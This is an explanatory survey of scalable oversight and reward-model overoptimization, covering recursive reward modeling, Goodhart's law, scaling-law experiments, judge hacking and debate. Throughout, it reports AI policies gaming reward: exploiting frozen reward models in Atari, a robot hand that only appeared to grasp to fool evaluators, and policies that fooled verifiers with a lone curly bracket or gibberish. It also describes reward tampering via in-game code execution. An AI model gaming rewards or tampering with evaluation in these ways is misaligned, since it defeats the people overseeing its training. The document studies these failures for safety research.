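# Do stronger evaluators limit the gaming of learned reward models? The scalable oversight argument and its critics

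## The problem, and the proposal to assist the evaluator

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions which earned more reward become more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score, and for a mathematics problem with a known answer, it can come from a program that compares answers, but nobody has a formula for how helpful a reply is or how good a novel is. For such tasks, developers often train a second system, a *reward model*, to predict which behavior people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this as turning human judgments into a reusable evaluator. The system that learns to earn the reward is called the *policy*. The *evaluator* is the person, person with AI help, or language model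 that makes the original judgments of the policy's output.

A reward model makes mistakes, and a system trained hard against it tends to find them. Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. Its advocates hope to limit the damage from these mistakes by strengthening the evaluator. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) set out an early version, recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems trained earlier help a person judge those trained later. How much a stronger evaluator can help depends on where the reward model's mistakes come from.

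### Training a reward model, and training against it

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the basic cycle. A person watches two short clips of the policy's behavior and picks the better one. A neural network fits a reward function that would explain these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on that function, and the person compares new clips. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback, which took less than an hour of a person's time. During training, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, so the network rather than the person scored nearly all of it.

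Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied the method to nine Atari games, adding demonstrations by a skilled player and hiding the game's own score from the policy. Their clips lasted about 1.7 seconds. Write $\hat R(A)$ for the rewards that the reward model assigns over clip $A$, added up. The model's predicted probability that the evaluator prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

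$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. On the schedule with the most comparisons, the evaluator supplied 6,800 over 50 million steps of play, which covers less than 1% of what the policy did. Each comparison also records only which clip was better, not by how much, so a clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when compared with a clip worth 10.

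Everything outside that 1% is the reward model's estimate, and the policy learns whatever behavior makes that estimate high. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

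A policy trains on a *proxy score*, which stands in for a *gold score*, the measure of real success. *Goodharting*, or overoptimization, means continuing to train when the proxy score rises but the gold score stays flat or falls. The two scores can diverge in more than one way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates only loosely with skill, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. A worse failure arises when optimization leads outside the range in which the correlation held, because behavior there can change sharply and without warning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case closer to language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

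Ibarz and colleagues produced an unusually clean example of a policy gaming its reward model. They took reward models that had already trained successful players, froze them so that new feedback could not correct them, and used each one to train a new policy from scratch. The frozen models did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than reward models that kept learning alongside the policy, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the new policy found loopholes in the frozen model, so the predicted reward kept climbing while the actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues reproduce this result as their concrete example of the problem.

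In most of these experiments, the "evaluator" was a program that ranked clips by the game's true reward. The frozen models appear to come from such runs, because Ibarz and colleagues took each one from the best of several runs, and they had only a single run where humans did the labeling. If so, the evaluator made almost no mistakes, and the policy exploited differences between the evaluator's judgments and the learned model's imperfect copy of them. A smarter evaluator would have done little to reduce those differences.

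### Two kinds of error

That gap is *reward-model error*, the difference between the reward model's scores and the evaluator's own judgments. *Evaluator error* is the difference between the evaluator's judgments and what the user really wants. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model's score for some behavior, $h$ the score the evaluator would give after looking at it, and $r^*$ its real worth to the user. Then

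$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - h) + (h - r^*)$$

and a policy can profit from either bracket. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists the two matching assumptions behind current training on human feedback: raters recognize good performance, and reward models represent the raters faithfully.

The standard example of evaluator error is a robot hand that OpenAI tried to train to grasp an object. The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video, and the people watching approved. A reward model that copied the evaluators' judgments perfectly would still have rewarded this trick, and more labels of the same kind would have reinforced the error. OpenAI fixed the problem with a very small form of assistance to the evaluators, adding thick white lines to the scene so that they could estimate depth.

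The Atari experiments include less famous cases. When humans replaced the labeling program, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points in Pong and Breakout, so the policy could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. They also made simple labeling mistakes at a rate of 5% to 10%, but Ibarz and colleagues found that this did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the problem was that evaluators consistently rewarded the wrong behavior.

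Assistance addresses evaluator error directly, but it affects reward-model error less directly. Better labels do not by themselves make the reward model reproduce them more accurately, although an assistant could search for behavior that the model scores wrongly and show it to the user.

Some training methods have no separate reward model. Instead, they use a *judge*, a language model whose verdict is the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies judges in this role. In that case $\hat r = h$, so the first bracket vanishes and only evaluator error remains. The total error is not necessarily smaller, because a judge is also a neural network whose labels can be brittle or exploitable. Every quirk that would have counted as reward-model error now counts as evaluator error.

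### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues, most of them then at DeepMind, rest their proposal on two assumptions. The first is that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs in pictures, given enough labeled data. The second assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They grant that there are exceptions, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question, but they think that asking for an explanation along with the answer makes evaluation easier again.

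Jan Leike, the first author, defended the second assumption at more length in December 2022, by then at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. One of his examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. He also lists counterexamples, such as that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. He adds that outputs an adversary has constructed may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, which seems more damaging to his argument than the counterexamples. Training a policy against an evaluator is a search that favors whatever the evaluator overrates, so ordinary outputs may be the wrong case to reason from.

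Given the two assumptions, the user can begin by training an agent, $A_1$, by plain reward modeling on a task simple enough to judge unaided. When training $A_2$ on a harder task, the user judges its outcomes with $A_1$'s help, and the reward model learns from those assisted judgments. Each later agent $A_k$ is evaluated in the same way, with help from $A_{k-1}$. The help can consist of background information, a summary of a large amount of data, an interpretation of what is going on inside $A_k$, or the solution to a subproblem that the user has chosen. $A_{k-1}$ learns to help judge $A_k$'s task rather than perform it, and the scheme works only if helping to judge is the simpler and narrower task. Training the agents in strict sequence is easiest to picture, but Leike and colleagues expect that in practice it may be better to train them jointly, possibly as copies of a single model.

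The proposal's main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To reward it, the user would have to read all of each draft, which is slow and expensive. So assistants extract the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarize how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any one of these jobs, and the user can train an assistant for each by reward modeling. The user then scores the novel based on the assistants' reports. With each further level of assistants, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the detail to assistants that have earned some trust.

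Tasks with no answer key, such as writing a novel, have remained difficult. In January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the team had not made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025.

The example of the novel also shows a weakness in the scheme. Leike and colleagues warn that the breakdown of the evaluation has to be exhaustive, because if the user neglects one aspect of the outcome, the new agent may optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Suppose the reports cover plot, grammar, character and prose, but nobody checks whether the text is original. Then the agent could copy chapters from existing books without penalty, and doing so might well raise every score the assistants report. They suggest applying the same method to the breakdown itself, with one agent proposing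 how to divide up the evaluation and a second pointing out what the division omits. This catches an omission only if the second agent can think of it.

### The analogy with quantifiers

Leike and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, to argue that the recursion reaches far. Ordinary reward modeling resembles solving a formula $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$: the agent proposes a behavior $x$, and the user checks whether it passes the test $\varphi$. Problems in the class NP have this form. For example, known algorithms can take exponential time to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that such problems really are harder to solve than to check, and Leike and colleagues take this to support their second assumption.

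Adding an assistant gives $\exists x\, \forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$. After Vika (2018), in *New safety research agenda*, announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked what the second quantifier had to do with anything, and Leike's answer there is clearer than the paper. One agent proposes a plan $x$. The assistant proposes the largest weakness $y$ in the plan. The user decides whether $y$ is a real weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. The planner succeeds only with a plan that survives every objection. Each further level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all", and since mathematicians can write practically any formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations, the space of tasks looks very general. (Leike remarked on the resemblance to debate, where an opponent argues against a proposed answer.)

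Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied in the same thread that the analogy is loose, because training does not find the optimal action at each step. This matters because "for all $y$" covers every possible objection, whereas a trained assistant supplies only the worst one it finds. A plan can pass because it is sound or because its flaw is of a kind that this assistant misses, and the user's verdict is the same in both cases.

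### Reward hacking in the 2018 proposal

Leike and colleagues define reward hacking as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to undesired behavior, as in the frozen Atari runs. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward: the user's feedback, the observations that the reward model sees, the code, or the memory location that stores the reward. Their example is Super Mario World, where a player can execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory raise its own score directly. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this. They would rely instead on securing the software, the hardware, and the feedback.

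"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" argues that reward gaming problems are "in principle solvable by improving the reward model." It supports this with an existence proof. If any courses of action count as aligned, one can define a reward function that rewards only those, and a policy that is optimal for this function will follow one of them. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether anyone could learn such a function from a realistic amount of feedback. The paper calls whether gaming can be overcome in practice one of the biggest open questions and "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". As encouraging evidence, it cites successes in small grid worlds, Atari and simulated motor control.

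The remedy with the best evidence at the time was online feedback, in which the user keeps labeling new behavior while the policy trains. When the policy finds a loophole, examples show up among the clips, the user marks them down, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only where they had frozen the feedback. With online training, they still saw periods when the learned reward rose while the game score dropped, especially with noisy labels, but these were temporary. Leike and colleagues also suggest training agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model, so the user can review the failures and add them to the data. They worry that this could require more labeling than is feasible.

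Online feedback corrects reward-model error only if the evaluator recognizes an exploit on seeing it. The program that labeled the Atari clips could hardly miss one, but the people watching the robot hand did, and another thousand clips would not have helped them. The main argument for assistance is that it is supposed to keep the evaluator's judgments close to what the user wants, since fresh labels only keep the reward model close to those judgments.

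The 2018 paper barely discusses the evaluator as a target, a problem Wei Dai raised in the thread under Vika's post. Dai argued that people judge reliably only within a limited range of situations, and that a very intelligent AI pursuing reward could change a user's surroundings enough to put the user far outside that range. The paper's section on reward hacking does not mention this possibility. Leike called the problem obviously important but out of scope, since the paper deals with aligning a single agent to a single user. Dai was not satisfied, with some reason, because it is hard to define alignment to a user without specifying what happens when the user's judgment becomes unreliable.

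### The induction argument

Leike and colleagues argue that the last agent in a chain of assistants can be trusted. Their argument is modeled on mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every number by proving it for the first and showing that each case implies the next. The user can judge $A_1$ unaided, so $A_1$ comes out aligned. If $A_{k-1}$ is aligned, its help is honest and competent, so the user judges $A_k$ correctly and $A_k$ comes out aligned too. The argument holds only if reward modeling yields aligned agents at each step and errors do not build up from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues list the second condition as an important open question.

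A toy calculation shows how much the final error depends on whether each level reduces or amplifies the error it inherits. Suppose each level multiplies the inherited error by $c$ and adds one unit of its own, so that $e_k = c\,e_{k-1} + 1$. If $c$ is one half, because each level catches half of the previous level's mistakes, the error never exceeds 2, however many levels there are. If $c$ is 1, the tenth level has an error of 10. If $c$ is 1.5, because a misled evaluator trains a more misleading assistant, the tenth level has an error of about 113. Leike and colleagues hope to achieve something like the first outcome by using ensembles of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They report no measurements, and later work on whether errors accumulate belongs with the discussion of the critics' objection.

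### What "bounding" Goodharting could mean

Advocates and critics often misunderstand each other about whether stronger evaluators "bound" overoptimization, because the word covers at least three claims. As training continues, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. A stronger evaluator might move the peak later, so that exploitation starts after more training. It might make the fall shallower, so that exploitation levels off at a smaller loss. Or it might guarantee that the loss stays under a fixed limit however hard developers optimize. A later peak is useful if developers know when to stop. A shallower fall is observed only over the range of training that someone has tried. Only the fixed limit would hold for policies much stronger than any yet tested.

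A fixed limit does follow from a strong enough assumption about error. Suppose that the proxy score is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ for any behavior whatever. Let $\hat x$ be the behavior with the highest proxy score and $x^*$ the one that is really best. Then

$$r^*(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat x) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat r(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; r^*(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

so even perfect optimization of the proxy costs the user at most $2\varepsilon$. The words "for any behavior whatever" carry all the weight. A small *average* error gives no such guarantee, because optimization can lead straight to the exceptions. Hero is a case in point. The learned reward there tracked the true score well on the play of a successful policy, and a new policy trained on a frozen reward model found a way to exploit it all the same.

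In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a related result, that the effect of heavy optimization depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Long tails make harm more likely. This is a difficulty for assisting an evaluator, because an assistant that catches the ten most common mistakes reduces the average error but may leave rare, very large errors uncorrected.

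Leike and colleagues do not claim to have established any bound. They want a technique that keeps working for agents with superhuman performance, which calls for something like the fixed limit. The induction argument would point toward such a limit if its conditions held, but they leave open whether those conditions hold and say outright that success is not guaranteed. The phrase "solvable in principle" applies to a reward model with nothing left to exploit, and it implies nothing about how much exploitation an imperfect one allows. The Atari results show that continual correction kept hacking from persisting in nine games, with the policies of 2018.

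Four years later, Leike adopted the modest reading. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that no metric can be optimized indefinitely, but some are good enough to optimize for a while before a better one has to replace them. He argued that recursive reward modeling will not scale indefinitely either, but that it only has to work until AI systems can do much of the alignment research themselves.

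## Experiments with larger reward models and stronger judges

If optimizing a metric helps only up to a point, developers need to know where that point is and whether a better reward model delays it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion (6B) parameters and treated its score as the gold score. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labeled by the larger model, and optimized a 1.2B language model against each proxy.

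### How far a policy moves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by how far the policy had moved from where it started. Their yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

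Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the initial policy, $\pi$ is the optimized policy, and the average is over answers $y$ sampled from $\pi$. If those answers are typically 1,000 times more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{init}}$, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. For small changes in the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues use its square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, as a distance.

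They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favorite, with no training at all. The divergence is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and uses up far more divergence for the same improvement, so a given $d$ does not mean the same amount of optimization in both. The gold score $R$, set to zero for the initial policy, followed a different curve for each:

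$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the gain from optimizing, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues chose the curve for best-of-$n$ using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning is wrong very close to the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives fitted worse.

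$\beta$ decreased smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed, so a larger reward model helped almost entirely by slowing the decline that $\beta$ measures.

### A later peak, and no floor

An example with invented values shows what a smaller $\beta$ buys. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, is zero, which is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It comes back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and let a larger reward model lower $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4:

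| Invented example, $\alpha = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2.72 | 4.48 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 7.39 | 12.2 |
| Gold score at $d = 20$ | −10.0 | −4.0 |

The larger model is better in every row. But $\log d$ grows without limit, so for any $\beta$ above zero the bracket eventually turns negative, and multiplying it by the growing $d$ makes the loss unbounded. With $\beta = 0.4$ the gold score also reaches −10, at a distance of about 29 instead of 20. These curves support two of the three possible meanings of "bounding" overoptimization, a later peak and a shallower fall, but contradict the third, a fixed limit. Gao and colleagues write that the $\beta$ term leads to "an unbounded loss of utility" in the limit. This is a property of curves fitted over a finite range, so it is weak evidence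 that real losses are unbounded, but it is a good reason not to cite the experiment as evidence of a limit.

Developers can of course limit the loss by limiting $d$. The usual tool is a penalty on KL divergence during training. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping early: the policy halted sooner on the same curve, and the gold score at any given distance was no better. (Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.)

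Gao and colleagues compared a 6B policy with the 1.2B one and found that the larger policy did not exploit the reward model much faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly equal. The larger policy gained less because it started out better. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that the trends could break once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

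### Retraining the reward model

The same curve gives an estimate of what fresh feedback is worth. Split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches and train a new reward model before each. Each stretch contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and $k$ of them add up to

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so retraining adds $\beta d \log k$. In the invented example with $\beta = 0.5$, four rounds would lift the gold score at $d = 7.39$ from zero to about 5.1. The formula also implies that the peak moves out in proportion to $k$. A developer who wants to go ten times as far without passing it has to retrain ten times as often.

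This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. It also requires the curve to hold over short distances, where it fits worst. Taken literally, it implies that retraining often enough could raise the score without limit, and Gao and colleagues say that it can hold only up to some maximum $k$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds of RLHF, with reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. After one round, pushing the policy past a divergence of about 200 nats drove the gold score below its starting value. After four rounds, the score stayed above zero even past that divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, though, and some overoptimization remained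 after the fourth in every variant they tried.

The loop worked best when it kept all earlier comparisons and restarted the policy from its original state each time. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The simple formula does not account for this damage because it treats every stretch of training as a fresh start. The larger reward models again did better than the smaller ones.

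### How much the labels can support

More labels also reduced overoptimization in the OpenAI experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and reveals nothing about any others. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, so even perfect use of the labels cannot gain much more than that. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the gain separately, and together they give

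$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice is to let the divergence budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gold score depends on $M$, using a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt and did not train any policies.

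Their limit applies only to how much optimization can help, not to how much it can harm. The ideal proxy in their theory is the expected gold reward given the labels, and optimizing it harder eventually stops helping but never hurts on average. Real reward models do cause harm when optimized hard, so they must differ from this ideal in ways the theory does not describe. The theory also allows for noisy labels, but not for consistently wrong ones like those for the robot hand.

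### The gold standard is also a model

The OpenAI experiments have the same restriction, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. They treated the 6B model's scores as the truth, so they measured reward-model error but not evaluator error. They mention recursive reward modeling as an approach to evaluator error.

The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct, and one of its sample questions shows the problem with this. The prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34, an ordinary case of overoptimization. Among 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole answer as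 the best of the three, even though the riddle's usual answer is a sponge.

A "larger reward model" here means a better copy of a fixed evaluator, which is different from a stronger evaluator. Testing the effect of a stronger evaluator requires a task whose gold score comes from a source other than that fixed evaluator.

### Judges that do not see the answer

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with known answers. The reward came from a frozen language model that saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and judged whether the solution was right. A program computed the gold score by comparing the final number with the answer key. Because the judge's verdict was itself the reward, a policy could game the reward only by exploiting the judge's errors.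 Wang tested 12 pairs of policy and judge, with two to four training runs for each.

The main measure is the *fooled fraction*. Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pair such that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions. Some wrong solutions also passed, and their share is the initial false-positive rate, $\text{FPR}_0$. The fooled fraction is how much of the remaining room the policy has used up:

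$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

The measure is 0 if wrong solutions pass no more often than at the start of training and 1 if they all pass. It tended to rise and then level off, and the *plateau* is its average over training steps 101 to 150.

Larger judges from the same family had lower plateaus. Against the 0.5B policy, the plateau was 0.98 for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, 0.82 for the 3B one and 0.37 for the 7B one. This agrees with Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), who found that weakening a frozen judge speeds up hacking. Across families, however, size was a poor guide to the plateau. Among judges of 7B to 8B, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2, so the 7B OLMo judge did slightly worse than the 3B Qwen judge.

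The judge's ability to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones before training began was a better predictor. Wang measured this by the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Judges that discriminated better tended to be gamed less, but with only 12 pairs, the strength of the relationship is very uncertain.

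The fooled judges accepted fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The best judge in the experiment prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but no policy trained with a judge clearly became better at mathematics. The largest average gain in accuracy on new problems was under 4 percentage points, measured on the policy's single most likely answer. With the weakest Qwen judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while the judge came to accept practically everything the policy wrote. With the 7B judge, accuracy stayed at 33%. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the 0.5B policy still made no detectable gain, but the 1.5B policy gained about 5 points, so the judges had limited that policy's improvement.

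### Judge quality, or the gap between judge and policy

Wang investigated whether the outcome depends on the judge's strength alone or on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. If the gap matters, scalable oversight requires evaluators to improve as policies do; otherwise, a good enough judge should stay good enough.

The experiment could not settle this, for a reason that lies in the definition of the gap:

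$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy})$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With only two policies, the last term takes only two values. Among judges paired with the same policy, ranking them by gap and ranking them by quality give the identical order, so only comparisons between the two policies can tell the explanations apart.

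Wang had planned two such comparisons, and both contradicted the prediction based on the gap. The 0.5B policy with the 3B judge had a gap of 2.40, while the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge had one of 1.49. If the gap determined how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long to reach a fooled fraction of one half, but it got there 3.5 times sooner. Over all 12 pairs, however, the interval for the difference between the two correlations with the plateau runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang does not claim that either predictor is better. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%), so Wang did not test the case that worries critics most, in which the policy is much more capable than its judge.

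### Accurate judges that fail under training

Wang's judges were general-purpose models with no extra training for the task. When a judge is trained for the task, higher accuracy may not bring more resistance to gaming. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers, which are judges that do see the correct answer and only have to decide whether the policy's answer matches it. Hand-written matching rules rejected about 14% of correct answers because of their format. Adding an off-the-shelf 1.5B model to review the rejections raised the trained policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

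Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that model to be a better verifier. On a fixed test set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But it did worse when used to train a policy. After about 450 iterations the reward rose sharply without a similar improvement in the scores from GPT-4o, which they used as the gold standard, and the run later collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single curly bracket or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier marked correct.

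The policy did not learn to fool the original verifier in the same training, but the verifier was still vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues tried such tricks by hand, empty symbols fooled it 24% of the time, not far below the 30% for the fine-tuned one. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the tricks. If so, a judge that looks safe with today's policy could fail with a stronger one.

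Larger judges were generally harder to fool with these tricks, but the benefit was uneven. Across all the tricks, the success rate was 1.2% against a general 72B Qwen model and 12.0% against a mathematics-specialized model of the same size. The type of judge mattered more than its size. A 3B verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was more accurate than the fine-tuned model and almost impossible to fool with these tricks. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold standard throughout training. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives the policy a way to influence the verdict. High accuracy therefore does not make a judge exploitable, but testing a judge on fixed answers is a poor way to find out whether it can be exploited.

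Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar mismatch in creative writing, where there is no answer key. Their gold standard was a 32B model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. They used this model to train judges of 0.6B to 14B. At every size, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. With a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating under the gold standard peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run. With an untrained version of the same judge, the policy ended at 542, even though that judge was far less accurate on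 the fixed set.

Size was the more dependable advantage. Raychev and colleagues kept the policy at 4B parameters and found that, among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones continued to improve the policy's stories even when the judge was bigger than the policy. Size helped less consistently for judges that reasoned first. Both results depend on a gold model that agreed with Reddit's voters on 79% of human-written pairs. Nobody has checked how well it judges stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a copy of it.

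## Debate as a way to strengthen a weak judge

A larger judge gives the policy fewer mistakes to exploit, but it still has to find the flaws in each answer by itself. Debate keeps the same judge and adds an opponent that is rewarded for convincing the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate in the same year as recursive reward modeling and with a similar aim.

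### The 2018 argument

Debate is a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Both may give the same answer, so the rules never force either agent to defend a falsehood.

In one example, two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport but can follow each step. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration. If both agents choose their strongest move each time, the result is evidence about all the arguments they didn't make.

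The debate proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question. They hope that, if it is true, agents trained against each other will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because a good opponent would expose any lie.

They also prove a theorem about an idealized version of the game. With enough turns and perfect play, a judge that can do only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This result takes the quantifier analogy for recursive reward modeling further.

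Counting prime numbers shows how debate can help a weak judge. Suppose an agent states how many primes there are below $2^{20}$ (about a million). The judge cannot count them, but can demand the count for the lower half of the range and get the upper half by subtraction. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The agent then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number remains, so the judge can catch a false total by doing some subtraction and checking whether that number is prime.

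Irving and colleagues warn that such results are only analogies. The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge that never errs on the final check.

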